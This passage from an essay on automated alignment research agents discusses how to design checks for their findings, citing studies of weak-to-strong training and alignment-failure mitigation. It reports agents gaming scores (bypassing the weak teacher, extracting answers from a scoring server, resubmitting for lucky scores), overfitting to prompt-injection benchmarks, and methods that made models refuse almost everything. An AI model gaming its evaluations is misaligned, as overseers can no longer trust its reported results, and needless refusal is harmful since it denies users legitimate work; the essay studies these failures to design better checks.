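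The best method also worked on mathematics (0.94), but less well on code (0.47). Another of the agents' best methods scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at code. One idea gave no significant gain when the researchers tried it in Anthropic's production training. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them. This supports the case for designed checks, although they don't report how many hours they spent.

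Such a score can't replace a check on an interpretability finding. For example, one method that scored 0.93 used a probe on the strong model's activations that was meant to find a direction representing truth. The score shows that the whole method trained a better model, but not that the direction represents truth. The method could have worked just as well if the direction represented something else useful for the task.

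In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy, each with three to five benchmarks. They first inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each benchmark by hand. They scored each method on how far it closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on each benchmark, then combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one benchmark scored zero overall.

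For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents, because they could keep revising their methods after seeing results, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods per problem, compared with about four human ideas. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard errors above the average by chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

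The better evidence is that, on all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The check on general ability was weaker. Instruction-following fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but they all passed because the test was too small to distinguish such a drop from noise.

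### How agents wear out a check

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines optimise for it. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof that an agent optimising a limited set of measurements must neglect the qualities they omit. The problem can arise without retraining the agent. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that choosing among several outputs by score can also exploit an evaluator's mistakes.

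Suppose a check wrongly passes 5% of bad findings, and an agent can revise a bad finding until it passes. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance, the chance of getting through in k attempts is:

1 − 0.95^k

If a check wrongly passes a false explanation 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false pass is 40% after ten independent attempts and 90% after 45. An agent in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study reworded one explanation 45 times. Rewordings of the same sentence aren't independent, so the real chance would be lower, but a 5% error rate measured on single attempts would still be misleading. The team should record how many attempts each finding took and test those that pass once on data the agents haven't used.

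Some agents look for ways to score well without doing the task. In the April study, one found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to choose it without using the weak teacher at all. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

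The August study had stronger protections. Agents never saw the test questions, and an AI monitor had to approve each method's code before training. Each agent also had to describe its method in writing before seeing any results. A second monitor later flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 were among the methods the study reported, though the monitor may have missed some cheating.

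Even without cheating, agents can optimise too narrowly for a benchmark. Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the data a model reads), and the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two similar, unseen benchmarks, the method widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, some high-scoring methods made the model refuse almost everything, and compliance with harmless requests fell as low as 6%. A separate check for excessive refusals rejected these methods.

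Using several benchmarks helps, but further optimisation against them may still stop improving the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested methods from different parts of the ranking in a separate audit, in which an AI system invents new scenarios and scores the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the figures were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The winning methods therefore did little or no better in the audit than those from the middle of the ranking. With four methods on each of two problems, the evidence is only suggestive, but a team could use the same comparison to decide when its agents should stop optimising.

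### Which findings a check can score

A designed check works for a finding that predicts something a script can measure on new inputs. To test the "previous-token head" label, a team could require the agent to predict, before seeing the test texts, that the previous token will receive the most attention at least 80% of the time. A person would have to choose the 80% threshold only once, and a script would then find that the actual figure is 42% and reject the label.

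| Finding | Possible check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A feature label | Predict the feature's activity on new texts and its effect in steering | Whether the wording is too broad or too narrow to be useful |
| The role of an attention head | Predict its attention and the effect of patching it on new prompts | How often the prediction has to hold |
| A circuit explanation | Predict the effect of changing several components together | Whether the explanation leaves out anything important |
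| A claim that a model has no hidden goal | Measure how often the same method finds planted goals | Whether a real hidden goal would resemble the planted ones |

A check has to test predictions that a rival explanation would get wrong. For example, an attention head that attends to names and one that attends to the previous token can behave identically on sentences about John and Mary, so the check needs sentences on which they would behave differently.

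For a claim that something is absent, the check tests the method rather than the claim. Knowing that an agent finds 90% of planted goals is useful, but a goal that arose naturally could be much harder to find. No script can settle whether a finding matters or whether an agent gave up too early on a promising method. The two papers that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected had problems of this kind, and experts needed days to judge them.

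### Is check design the next bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues write that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. Anthropic says more cautiously that evaluation could become the core bottleneck. Both claims draw on a problem that the researchers chose because it was unusually easy to score.

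For an interpretability team, whether designing checks saves time depends on how often each check gets reused. The team in the earlier examples, with 30 hours a week, could design and validate one 124-hour check about every four weeks. If each check scores 500 findings before it becomes obsolete, researchers spend an average of 0.45 hours per finding, including design, and can handle 67 findings a week instead of 13.6. If each check scores only 50, they can handle about 11, fewer than if they reviewed everything by hand. Designing checks could therefore worsen the bottleneck for a team whose questions change every month.

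There is some evidence that designing checks is a better use of researchers' time than suggesting ideas. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people then refine the best ones. But the result of the comparison applies only to problems that already had good benchmarks. Human ideas might be worth more where there is no score to guide the agents.

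Human judgement also enters through the choice of benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the August paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because fallible people chose them. Chen and colleagues also warn that new or rare failures have no benchmarks yet, and that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If teams give agents only questions they can score, such failures could receive less research.

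Agents could help write the checks. Chen and colleagues propose a system that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full evaluation. If agents cut the design time from 80 hours to 8 and validation still took 44, the break-even point would fall from 62 findings to 26. Validation would then take most of the time, and a team can't safely skip it because a mistake in a check can affect every finding it scores.
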